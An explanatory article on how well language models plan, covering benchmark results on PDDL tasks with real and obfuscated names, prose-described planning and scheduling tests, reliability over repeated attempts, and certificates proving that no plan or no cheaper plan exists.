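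The models did best in domains with repetitive plans. In Spanner, GPT-5 and both Gemini 3 models solved all 45 tasks, while LAMA solved 15. The models did worst in Rovers, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about half as many tasks as the best planner, and they also trailed the planners in Sokoban. Boxes in Sokoban can be pushed but not pulled, so one push into a corner can make a task unsolvable. Such irreversible mistakes can't fully explain the models' weak results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planners in Floortile, where robots cannot cross a tile after painting it.

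Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps in Miconic, so compounding errors do not rule out very long plans. But long Miconic plans are easier than their length suggests, because the lift can always serve its passengers one at a time, with about four actions each. The largest task had 470 passengers, so a very long plan may repeat one short routine hundreds of times. Gemini 3.1 Pro often took a similarly simple approach in Blocksworld by putting every block on the table first, which wastes moves, but the test did not penalize that.

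### The same tasks with meaningless names

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string and ran the test again. (A predicate is a relation such as "at" or "in".)

| | Standard tasks solved | Obfuscated tasks solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
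| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Every model did worse when random strings replaced meaningful names, so the names still helped. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved only three fewer tasks than the competition winner. Its reasoning traces were much longer than on the standard tasks, and some reached the model's limit of 65,536 tokens.

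A model can sometimes recognize a domain even after it has been renamed. The Gemini models reveal their reasoning traces, and those of Gemini 3.1 Pro show that it often identified the original domain from the structure of the rules. For example, if an agent on a grid moves objects by pushing them, the domain is probably Sokoban, whatever the names are. The model consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. When it recognized a domain, it could have used anything it had learned about that domain in training.

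If recognition had been responsible for the good results, the model should have lost far more ground in the domains it failed to recognize. It did not:

| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Standard | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Four recognized domains | 104 | 97 |
| Four unrecognized domains | 141 | 134 |

It lost seven tasks in each group. In the unrecognized domains, it lost four in Childsnack and one in each of the others. This is good evidence that the model can plan from the stated rules alone, although it may have used similar tasks from its training without naming the domain in its trace.

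The obfuscated results also show how much chance affects these counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 Transport tasks with random names and 30 with real ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 Blocksworld tasks with random names and 35 with real ones. Random names are unlikely to make a task easier, so with a single attempt per task, differences of four or five within a domain are probably noise, and an overall lead of 11 tasks out of 360 is not decisive either.

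A smaller experiment from October 2026 found a much larger effect. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, took 40 small Blocksworld tasks and replaced a growing share of the predicate and action names with meaningless tokens:

| Share of names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

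The model was Qwen 2.5-72B, an openly available model from 2024, limited to 2,048 tokens per answer. It never declined to produce a plan. Its additional failures came from malformed actions and actions whose preconditions did not hold.

Using the same 40 tasks at every level was a sound design because only the names changed, but the sample is small. The number of valid plans fell from 27 to 16 after renaming, and the 95% confidence intervals (52% to 80% before, 26% to 55% after) overlap slightly. The same model produced valid plans for only 30% of another set of 40 Blocksworld tasks, and for 35% of a separately generated set with disguised names. Debnath and colleagues had no explanation for this pattern. Renaming fairly clearly hurt this model, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

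The two studies do not contradict each other, since Debnath and colleagues made no claim about frontier models. Gemini 3.1 Pro started from nearly the same success rate as Qwen, 68%, but lost only 4 percentage points where Qwen lost 27.5, even though Gemini's tasks were far larger. The most likely reasons are the differences between the models and their token limits. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a reasoning model and could write about 32 times as many tokens, and it used the most when the names were meaningless. Qwen's limit of 2,048 tokens left little space to work out what each symbol does and then track the state through a plan. The prompts also differed, since Corrêa and colleagues included two solved examples from other domains and Debnath and colleagues included none. The older results fit this explanation, as Qwen lost 41% of its valid plans, the same proportion as DeepSeek-R1, which dates from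 January 2025.

### Elementary skills

When a plan fails, the validator reports which step went wrong but not which skill the model lacked. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, tested eight of the skills that a planner needs, one at a time. They wrote ten questions per skill in each of 13 domains, 1,040 in all, and a program scored the answers. Even in the February 2026 version of the study, the 15 models date only from 2024 to August 2025, when OpenAI released the newest of them, GPT OSS. These are the scores of three of the models on five of the skills:

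| Skill | GPT-4o | o1-preview | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every action applicable in a state | 25% | 44% | 0% |
| List every fact that an action changes | 78% | 89% | 79% |
| Choose an action that brings the goal nearer | 55% | 80% | 78% |
| Find the first impossible step in a plan | 62% | 26% | 70% |
| Name an action that can never become applicable | 1% | 12% | 13% |

The first row is surprising, because checking which actions are applicable only requires comparing their preconditions with the current state. Kokel and colleagues concluded that the models lacked even this most basic ability. The other rows suggest a less drastic reading, because GPT OSS 120B chose an action that brought the goal nearer 78% of the time. Such an action must be applicable, so the model could clearly recognize some applicable actions.

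Part of the difference comes from the scoring. A list with even one missing or invented item scored zero. With partial credit for overlapping lists, o1-preview's score would have risen from 44% to 57%. Most models also had to answer within 1,000 tokens, and the GPT OSS models within 4,000. These limits probably hurt the reasoning models especially. DeepSeek-R1 scored 5% on listing applicable actions, while DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training, scored 21%. R1 may often have run out of tokens before it reached an answer.

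The strict scoring has a purpose, because a search program that relies on a model to list the available actions needs all of them. A missing action might be on the only route to the goal. An invented action is worse, since it can lead to a plan that does not work. To write one valid plan, however, a model needs only one suitable action at each step. A model can therefore score poorly on complete lists and still do well on whole plans, but the poor scores are a reason not to use it to list actions for a planner.

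In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues used the same benchmark to test whether planning is a single ability. They tested several families of models, allowing different amounts of reasoning, and used a statistical method to infer underlying abilities from which questions each model got right. Two abilities accounted for most of the pattern. The first, judging whether an action is applicable and what it changes, improved with larger models and longer reasoning traces. The second, working out which facts can ever become true and which must be true at some point in every plan, improved little with either. Writing a valid plan depends heavily on the first ability, while showing that no plan exists depends on the second, so progress on one task need not bring progress on the other.

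### Newer models

Tests of more recent models have used different tasks, so their success rates do not continue the series from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (September 2026) includes a small test of GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, two of OpenAI's cheaper models, at low reasoning effort. On Transport tasks from one generator, the share of valid plans quickly fell to nearly zero as the tasks grew. On Transport tasks from a second generator, GPT-5.4 mini stayed above 75%, while nano stayed below 50%. Only the method of producing the tasks differed, so a success rate on Transport depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose.

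The strongest recent models have done very well on sliding puzzles, in which numbered tiles on a 4×4 board move one at a time into a single empty square. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, gave seven models 400 boards in October 2026, some of them with blocked squares. Each model had three attempts per board and had to write all its moves in one reply, without tools. A program replayed the moves and stopped at the first illegal one. These are the shares of attempts that were legal throughout and ended at the goal:

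| Model | Shortest solution 10 to 40 moves | Shortest solution 50 or 60 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 11.7% |

The top three models each solved the puzzle in all 1,200 attempts. Their solutions were often longer than necessary, even though the prompt asked for the shortest. On the easier boards, Astra found a shortest solution in about a quarter of its attempts, and its solutions averaged 8 moves longer than the shortest possible. On the harder boards, they averaged 71 moves longer. When the weaker models failed, their moves were usually all legal but didn't reach the goal. On the easier boards, for instance, Haiku 4.5 failed this way in 389 attempts and made an illegal move in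 only 33.

These puzzles are easier than many planning tasks in two ways. Cheng and Ling used only boards with a solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its final place, so a solver never has to move a tile away and bring it back later. Any move can also be undone, so a model that notices a mistake has a chance to recover, unlike after a bad push in Sokoban. A perfect record on sliding puzzles shows that Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 can keep track of a board through long sequences of moves, but not whether they would close the gap with classical planners in Sokoban or Rovers.

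### What a valid plan costs

In 2024, o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 PlanBench tasks, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, and took about 40 seconds for each ordinary Blocksworld task. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 tasks on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost. It was just as fast on the disguised versions.

The models in the 2026 study solved much harder tasks, but they still needed far more computing resources than classical planners. Each planner ran on one processor core and typically needed only seconds for the tasks it solved. DeepSeek-R1 requires more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners, even where they solve as many tasks.

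Jendrik Seipp, who co-wrote the study, described the trade-off in June 2026 at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs*, part of ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning. According to the abstract of his talk in the workshop's programme, the latest models beat the strongest classical planners in several domains, but using a model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice". He recommends having the model write components for a planner instead, which is faster and cheaper and uses far less energy.

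The comparison also favours classical planners because every task in the study by Corrêa and colleagues came as a pair of PDDL files, which these planners can read directly. Most people who want a plan have no such files, and someone would have to write them before a classical planner could start.

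## Do plans hold up when the rules are given in ordinary language?

People who want a plan usually describe the situation in ordinary language. A program can still check the plan if researchers keep a formal version of the rules hidden from the model. PlanBench did this with toy blocks, and three studies from 2026 did it with rules closer to those of real work and travel.

### Planning ahead and acting step by step

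In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested models on 50 PDDL tasks described only in prose. GPT-5 drafted the descriptions and the researchers checked them by hand. The tasks cover five domains, each with eight solvable tasks and two unsolvable ones. Three of the domains are standard in planning research: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, and delivering packages by truck and plane. The other two, placing patients in hospital beds and assigning traffic to servers, were new.

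In the first server task, two servers each handle one "bucket" of traffic and a third bucket is waiting. The goal is to have all three buckets on server 1 and to have server 2 switched off. According to the description, a server must have no traffic before anyone can switch it off. The shortest valid plan has four steps:

1. Remove bucket 2 from server 2.
2. Assign bucket 2 to server 1.
3. Assign bucket 3 to server 1.
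4. Switch off server 2.

A plan that starts by switching off server 2 fails at once.

The models attempted every task in two ways. When planning ahead, a model read the whole description and either wrote a complete plan or declared the task unsolvable, and VAL checked the answer. When acting step by step, the model worked as an agent in a simulator, using tools to fetch the rules and the goal and then carrying out one action at a time. It could check the current state at any time, but a single impossible action ended the run. The four models, six ways of prompting and three agent designs produced 1,800 runs in total.

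| Share of the 40 solvable tasks solved | Planning ahead, plain request | Planning ahead, best prompt | Acting step by step, best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

Every model did worse when acting step by step. This is surprising, because Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that acting should never be harder than planning ahead in their simulator. An agent can copy any method of planning ahead by fetching the full task with four tool calls, working out the whole plan privately, carrying out the steps in order and reporting that it has finished. The simulator starts from the same state and applies the same rules as VAL, so a plan that VAL accepts also works there. Even for the longest task, whose shortest plan has 63 actions,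 copying takes 4 + 63 + 1 = 68 tool calls, and the agent may make 189.

The proof shows that a good agent is possible, but it doesn't show that a standard agent design will make a model behave like one. The agents in the study took only 7.3% of their actions after a fresh look at the current state, and in 58% of the runs with any action, the agent never looked at the state. About two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action.

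Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think a more likely cause than failing to look is that the agents commit to actions before they have a complete plan. Failing to look cannot be the whole explanation, since a model that plans ahead never looks either. The agents may also have lacked facts, because a model that plans ahead is given the full starting state, but an agent has to ask for it, and one that never asked may have relied on the short summary in the task overview. Some agents might also have recovered from an impossible action if the simulator had reported the error and let them continue instead of ending the run.

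More elaborate methods gave no clear benefit. Asking GPT-4o to reason in writing before giving its plan raised its score by 20 percentage points, but with only 40 tasks and many comparisons, the gain could be due to chance. A method that explores several partial plans and keeps the most promising ones used about 22 times as many tokens as a plain request and lowered the success rate of three of the four models. One agent design added a second call to the same model to review each action before the agent took it. With this critic, 66% of runs ended in an impossible action, compared with 67% without it, and 15% now ran out of tool calls because every rejected proposal counted towards the limit. The systems identified unsolvable tasks in only 8.9% of runs.

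None of these four models is a reasoning model, and the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from mid-2024. The researchers chose such models because the prompting methods and agent designs were invented for them, and because reasoning models already do some of what those methods do. The study is therefore good evidence that these methods did not make older models plan reliably, but it does not show how well current agents plan.

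### Good answers that break a rule

Reasoning models also break rules stated in prose. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, February 2026) tested six models on 200 business problems, such as scheduling shifts, routing delivery vans and choosing which warehouses to open. Each description listed every constraint and something to minimize or maximize, usually cost. The models had to answer in one reply without a solver, a program that searches for the best answer mathematically. The researchers used the solver Gurobi to find a provably best answer to each problem. A separate program then checked the models' answers against every constraint.

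An answer is feasible if it meets all the constraints. The second column below compares the cost or profit of the feasible answers with the best possible, where 100% is a perfect score.

| Model | Feasible answers | Average quality of feasible answers | Feasible and within 0.1% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 95.2% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 93.8% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 94.0% | 12.5% |
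| o4-mini | 50.5% | 89.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 96.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.5% | 94.8% | 8.5% |

Answers that met every constraint were usually close to the best possible, but a third or more of each model's answers broke at least one. A plan's score is a poor guide to whether the plan is valid, because breaking a constraint can improve the score. For example, the shortest route for a van that visits every customer might be 40 km, but if one customer is only home before 10 a.m., the shortest route that arrives in time might be 50 km. A model that ignores the time window may submit the 40 km route, which looks better than any valid one. Ignoring a constraint never worsens the best achievable score, because it removes no options and may add some. Tso and colleagues found that models often built sensible vehicle routes that ignored delivery windows. In the investment problems,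 models favoured investments with high returns but broke rules about how much money to keep in safer assets.

Each model also gave the wrong total value for its own solution in 20 to 34 of the 200 problems. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro produced a correct assignment but gave a total 2.3 times the true one.

The 65% figure is an average over very different kinds of problem. GPT-5.2-pro met every constraint in all 20 warehouse problems, but in only one of the 20 project schedules and none of the 20 problems that divided working hours among a crew. Without the last two kinds, its average would be about 81%. In project scheduling, all six models made the same mistake on nearly every problem, giving tasks less time than they needed. Tso and colleagues conclude that the models misunderstood how durations work. But because models from three companies made the same mistake, the wording of the problems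 may be partly responsible. For example, a task that runs from day 1 to day 3 lasts three days if both end days count and two if they don't. The published examples don't show whether this ambiguity caused the errors.

In 18 of the 1,200 attempts, the model failed because it used all its allotted tokens on reasoning and never gave an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 13 of the 22 attempts that produced no usable answer, so its feasibility score slightly understates how well it handled the constraints.

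### An itinerary whose parts look right

The constraints in a travel plan interact, because each booking limits what can come before and after it. For *WorldTravel* (February 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues wrote 150 requests for trips to Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. They collected opening hours, prices and recommended visit lengths from real venues and travel sites, then blocked some entry times so that many requests had only one workable schedule.

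One request describes a family of four who want to spend a day in Berlin learning about German history. They have to fit in three attractions, lunch and dinner:

| | Entry time | Minimum stay | Arrive early by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR Museum | 10:00 | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Lunch at Zur | | 1 hour | |
| Berlin Story Bunker | 14:00 | 4 hours | 15 minutes |
| Berlin Cathedral | 18:30 | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
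| Dinner at Rutz | | 2 hours | |

For illustration, suppose that every journey takes 15 minutes, that both restaurants have a table when the family arrives, and that a model proposes this schedule:

| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 10:00–12:30 | DDR Museum |
| 12:45–13:45 | Lunch at Zur |
| 14:00–18:00 | Berlin Story Bunker |
| 18:30–20:30 | Berlin Cathedral |
| 20:45–22:45 | Dinner at Rutz |

Every entry time is correct, every stay is long enough, and there is time for each journey. But the family leaves lunch at 13:45, when they should already be at the bunker for the entry checks, so they arrive 15 minutes late. If the bunker let them in at 14:15 instead, their four-hour visit would end at 18:15, and they would reach the cathedral late too, at 18:30.

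The mistake is in the morning, when the schedule keeps the family at the museum 30 minutes longer than necessary. They have 3 hours and 45 minutes between entering the museum and the deadline for arriving at the bunker. The shortest museum visit, lunch and two journeys take 3 hours and 30 minutes, which leaves only 15 minutes to spare. Ending the museum visit at 12:15 and starting lunch at 12:30 would fix the whole day, but nobody could spot the mistake from the schedule's entry for the museum alone.

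OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best of the ten models, producing workable schedules for 49 of the 150 requests (32.7%). Its success rate was 19.3% when it had to read the same information from screenshots of web pages. Five people with graduate-level education reached 77.9% on a sample of 30 requests.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often schedules met each type of timing constraint:

| Type of constraint | Average of seven models | GPT-5.2 |
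|---|---|---|
| Staying long enough | 42% | 50% |
| Choosing an available entry time | 27% | 34% |
| Leaving time to travel and arrive early | 40% | 75% |

These figures are shares of requests, and a request appears to count only if its schedule met every constraint of that type. GPT-5.2 met 78% of the individual timing constraints. A typical request has nine or ten of them, so if each had an independent 78% chance of being met, only about a tenth of the schedules would work. GPT-5.2's errors must therefore have clustered in certain requests. Entry times were its main weakness. It got all of them right in 51 requests, only two more than the number of fully workable schedules.

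Finding the information was not the main difficulty either. For the 30 requests with the most fixed entry times, the researchers gave the models all the relevant times in a structured list. GPT-5.2 produced workable schedules for 11 of the 30, the same number as without the list.

Wang and colleagues report that planning breaks down at around ten timing constraints. The average success rate fell from 36.3% with six or seven constraints to 18.3% with eight or nine, and to 3.4% with ten or eleven. The decline is clear, but the evidence for a threshold at ten is weaker. Many of the 150 requests are variations on the same underlying trip, so a few difficult trips could cause much of a sudden drop. GPT-5.2 also did slightly better on the 30 requests with the most fixed entry times than on the full set, which suggests that difficulty depends on more than the number of constraints.

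Newer models still have trouble planning travel. In *LiveGeo* (2026), a November test of agents that answer geographical questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 97.1% on judging whether a trip was feasible, but only about 19% to 21% on most checks of the routes they proposed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had outscored the best classical planner on PDDL tasks, so success on those tasks does not guarantee success when a model also has to gather facts with tools. GPT-5.6 Sol and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max also judged feasibility well and did better on the routes. *TREK* (2026), a July test of 15 models on 800 travel tasks, addresses a common doubt about whether the tasks in such tests can be solved. For every task, it includes a reference answer that passes all the checks. Reasoning did not help in the only pair of its models that allowed a comparison with and without it.

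### Average success and dependable success

A success rate from one attempt per task doesn't show whether a model would succeed again on the same task. Imagine two models that each answer 97 of 100 questions correctly. The first always fails the same three questions and no others. The second has a 3% chance of failing any question on each attempt. After four attempts at every question, the first model will have answered 97 questions correctly every time, and the second only about 89. After 20 attempts, the second model's total falls to about 54, while the first's is still 97. Users can learn to avoid the first model's mistakes but not the second's, which they can't predict.

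Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured this difference in November. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of one original and three close variations. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When a family counted only if the model answered every variation correctly on every try, their average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best model, with 92.4%.

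The top five models scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so their failures were mostly lapses on questions they could answer, as with the second imaginary model. The test probably exaggerates how common such lapses are in everyday use, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once. It is also not a planning test, and 73% of the wrong answers involved understanding images.

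A firm that asks for 200 delivery plans a day from a model with a 97% success rate should expect about six invalid ones, and it can't tell from the success rate which six. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran each combination of model and method only once per task, so their figures are averages. The share of tasks that a model would solve every time can only be the same or lower. Tso and colleagues also used one attempt per problem. They reran 20 problems and got identical answers, but had not yet tested whether setting the same problem in a different business would change the result. The best models' perfect records on sliding puzzles are better evidence of dependable planning, but those puzzles had a few exact rules. The models did not have to work out the rules from a description, such as that lunch must end by 13:30 on a day in Berlin.

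## Can a model show that no plan, or no better plan, exists?

Sometimes the useful result is that no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues give the example of a security team that checks whether any sequence of moves would let an attacker into its network and hopes to find none. A dispatcher who calls a delivery plan the cheapest makes a similar claim, that every cheaper sequence of actions fails. Replaying a plan in VAL cannot establish either claim.

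### Why absence is harder to show

Showing that no plan exists means ruling out every path from the start to the goal. As Eriksson, Röger and Helmert point out in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the task's description, so a program can list every reachable state of a small task but not of a large one.

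Some unsolvable tasks have a short proof that no plan exists, but complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that all do. Deciding that no plan exists is as hard as deciding that one does, because the same procedure answers both questions. If every unsolvable task had a proof that a program could check in polynomial time, PSPACE would equal NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have such proofs. Complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ.

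For a long time, planners gave no evidence when they reported that a task was unsolvable. The first planning competition for unsolvable tasks, in 2016, therefore had a rule against guessing. If a planner called a solvable task unsolvable, the organizers disqualified it from that whole domain.

### A set of states with no way out

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, proposed evidence that a separate program can check. Their certificate is a set S of states with three properties:

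- S contains the initial state;
- S contains no goal state;
- any action that is applicable in a state of S leads to a state of S.

A plan would have to start inside S and end outside it, but no action leads out of it, so a task with such a set has no plan. Conversely, every unsolvable task has at least one such set, because the set of states reachable from the start has all three properties.

One of the unsolvable tasks that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave to models in October 2026 makes a good example. A robot with two grippers has to carry balls to another room, but at the start neither gripper is free and neither is holding a ball. Suppose that ten balls are in room A and the goal is to have them all in room B. The robot has three kinds of action:

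| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| move from X to Y | robot in X | robot in Y | robot in X |
| pick up ball b in X with gripper g | robot in X; b in X; g free | g holds b | b in X; g free |
| drop ball b in X from gripper g | robot in X; g holds b | b in X; g free | g holds b |

Let S be the set of states in which no gripper is free, no gripper holds a ball and no ball is in room B. S contains the initial state but no goal state. Moving changes only the robot's location, so it leads to another state in S. Picking up a ball requires a free gripper, and dropping one requires a gripper that holds it, so neither action is applicable in S. These three cases cover all 82 concrete actions (2 moves, 40 pick-ups and 40 drops), so the task has no plan.

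The argument defines S by requiring 32 facts to be false and leaving the other 12 open, so S contains 2¹², or 4,096, states without the argument having to list them. The robot can reach only two of them, and some are impossible, such as those with the robot in both rooms at once. These extra states don't affect the proof, because S only has to exclude the goal and have no action that leads out of it. If someone added an action that resets a jammed gripper, the certificate would fail the third check, because that action would lead out of S.

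A planner can find this certificate mechanically by assuming that facts stay true once they become true. It starts with the initial facts, adds every fact that some applicable action would add, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here the only new fact is that the robot is in room B, and the facts that never appear are the 32 in the certificate. Other tasks are unsolvable for subtler reasons, and Eriksson and colleagues show how several other planning methods can produce certificates.

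The verifier checks the third property one action at a time. It describes S with a logical formula φ and the effect of action a with a formula τ that relates the state before the action to the state after it. It then tests whether τ and the truth of φ before the action together imply that φ holds afterward. This test can be very slow for arbitrary formulas, so certificates have to use restricted kinds of formula for which it takes polynomial time. However, some sets have no compact description of these kinds.

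Eriksson and colleagues tried this on 702 unsolvable tasks. With one search method, their planner proved 212 of them unsolvable when it did not have to write certificates. It wrote certificates for 136, and the verifier confirmed 123 within its limits. With another method, the numbers were 223, 191 and 155. The planner had 30 minutes per task and the verifier four hours, so checking a certificate can take longer than finding it. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends the idea to tasks whose actions take time, with a checker that is itself formally verified.

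### Proving that no plan costs less

A claim that a plan has the lowest cost needs similar evidence, with costs included. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) introduced certificates that no plan costs less than a given bound. The certificate describes a set of pairs, each with a state and the cost of reaching it, instead of a set of states.

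The truck example from Paris to London shows how this works. Suppose that each action costs 1. The claim is that no plan costs less than 3, and the certificate is a table of minimum costs:

| Situation | Cost so far is at least |
|---|---|
| package on the ground in Paris | 0 |
| package in the truck, truck in Paris | 1 |
| package in the truck, truck in London | 2 |
| package on the ground in London | 3 |

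The proof has three parts. First, the initial state satisfies the table, because the package is on the ground in Paris and the cost is 0. Second, no action can make the table false. Loading in Paris raises the minimum from 0 to 1, driving the loaded truck to London raises it from 1 to 2, and unloading there raises it from 2 to 3, but each of these actions also adds 1 to the cost. Every other action leaves the minimum unchanged or lowers it. Third, the table's minimum for the goal is 3, so no plan can reach the goal at a lower cost. VAL can confirm that "load, drive, unload" works and costs 3, so that plan is optimal.

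Real tasks have far too many situations for such a table, so Dold and colleagues write the argument as inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. If c₀, c₁ and c₂ are the binary digits of the cost, for example, "the cost is at least 3" becomes c₀ + 2c₁ + 4c₂ ≥ 3. The proof derives new inequalities from old ones by a few fixed rules, such as adding two inequalities, or dividing one by a whole number and rounding up. Dividing 2x + 2y ≥ 1 by 2 and rounding up gives x + y ≥ 1, so at least one of x and y is 1. An existing program, VeriPB, checks each derivation.

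They also modified A*, a standard search algorithm, to write such proofs as it runs. A* explores states in order of the cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come. It can skip a state if this total is no lower than the cost of the best plan. This is valid only if the estimate is never too high, so the log has to include a proof of that, along with the costs of the explored states. The checker can then verify the result without assuming that the planner is correct or repeating its search.

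Lower bounds are useful even when nobody knows the optimal plan. If a plan costs 100 and a certificate proves that no plan costs less than 95, a dispatcher knows that more searching could lower the cost by at most 5.

### Short plans without a proof

Language models often find shortest plans. Even with the older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested, 83% of the successful plans were as short as possible. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (April 2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on much larger Blocksworld tasks, designed so that a formula gives the length of a shortest plan.

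In one task with 50 blocks, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks are on top of block 3 and three are on top of block 16. All ten have to move, and so does block 3. Each move takes two actions, lifting the block and putting it down, so no plan has fewer than 22 steps. The model's plan reaches that minimum. The published summary of its reasoning includes this check that the plan is optimized: "No other interactions are possible. All seems good." The conclusion is correct, but the summary doesn't include the counting argument that supports it.

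Gemini 3 Pro found optimal plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, while an optimal classical planner solved none of the tasks within the 60-second limit. Bohnet and colleagues describe the model as following the theoretical optimum with near-perfect precision, but their own counts are lower than that suggests. On tasks with one goal block per tower, about 58% of the plans were valid, but only 21% of the tasks had optimal plans. With two goal blocks per tower, the share of valid plans was the same, but the share of optimal ones fell to 10%, and valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. A user without the formula for the theoretical optimum could not tell which plans were optimal.

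### Missed impossibilities and false alarms

The evidence on unsolvable tasks starts in September 2024, when Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview on 100 small Blocksworld tasks, each with a requirement added to its goal that made it impossible. The model correctly called 27% of them unsolvable. It returned an empty plan without explanation for 19% and a full plan that could not work for the other 54%. It never called a solvable task unsolvable.

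When random strings replaced the names, the model detected 16% of the unsolvable tasks and called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. If half of such tasks were unsolvable, the model would be right about 58% of the time when it called one impossible, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The older models in the October 2026 agent study usually attempted a task rather than declaring it unsolvable. They detected 8.9% of unsolvable tasks and wrongly declared a task unsolvable in only 1 of 1,440 runs on solvable ones. When they planned ahead, 13 of their 22 detections were on the gripper task, where the reason no plan can work is unusually easy to find.

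*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), a study of logical formulas, suggests one reason why models miss impossibilities. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. Llama3-70B, a model from 2024, correctly classified 53% of the satisfiable formulas and 16% of the unsatisfiable ones. When it wrongly called a formula satisfiable, its reasoning contained more testing of particular choices and less searching for a contradiction that would prove no choice works.

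More recent models can make the opposite mistake. In *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (April 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues asked models whether the points of a network could be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points share one. They also set a problem from quantum computing, fitting a network of variables onto a chip with limited wiring. About half of the examples of each problem had no solution.

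| | Colouring: impossible cases detected | Colouring: errors on possible cases | Wiring: impossible cases detected | Wiring: errors on possible cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.7% | 73.1% | 36.0% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.8% | 94.1% | 95.8% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 100% | 71.7% | 100% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the problem | 81.9% | 4.2% | 99.8% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 detected nearly every impossible colouring, but it was also wrong about 94% of the networks that did have a colouring. Answering "impossible" every time would have detected the impossible cases just as well, so a detection rate doesn't show whether a model can distinguish impossible cases from possible ones unless the false-alarm rate is reported too.

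The way someone asks the question also matters. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, August 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on matching problems. One problem resembles assigning doctors to hospitals, where both sides rank each other and may rank some options equally. A matching is "super stable" unless some doctor and hospital not paired with each other would each like the other at least as much as their current partner. If two doctors and two hospitals are all indifferent between their options, no super stable matching exists, because each doctor and the hospital they weren't paired with would like each other just as much as their current partners.

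When models were told they could report that no solution exists, they detected more impossible cases but also gave up on more solvable ones. Hosseini and colleagues chose problems for which fast algorithms can decide whether a solution exists, so inherent difficulty does not explain these mistakes.

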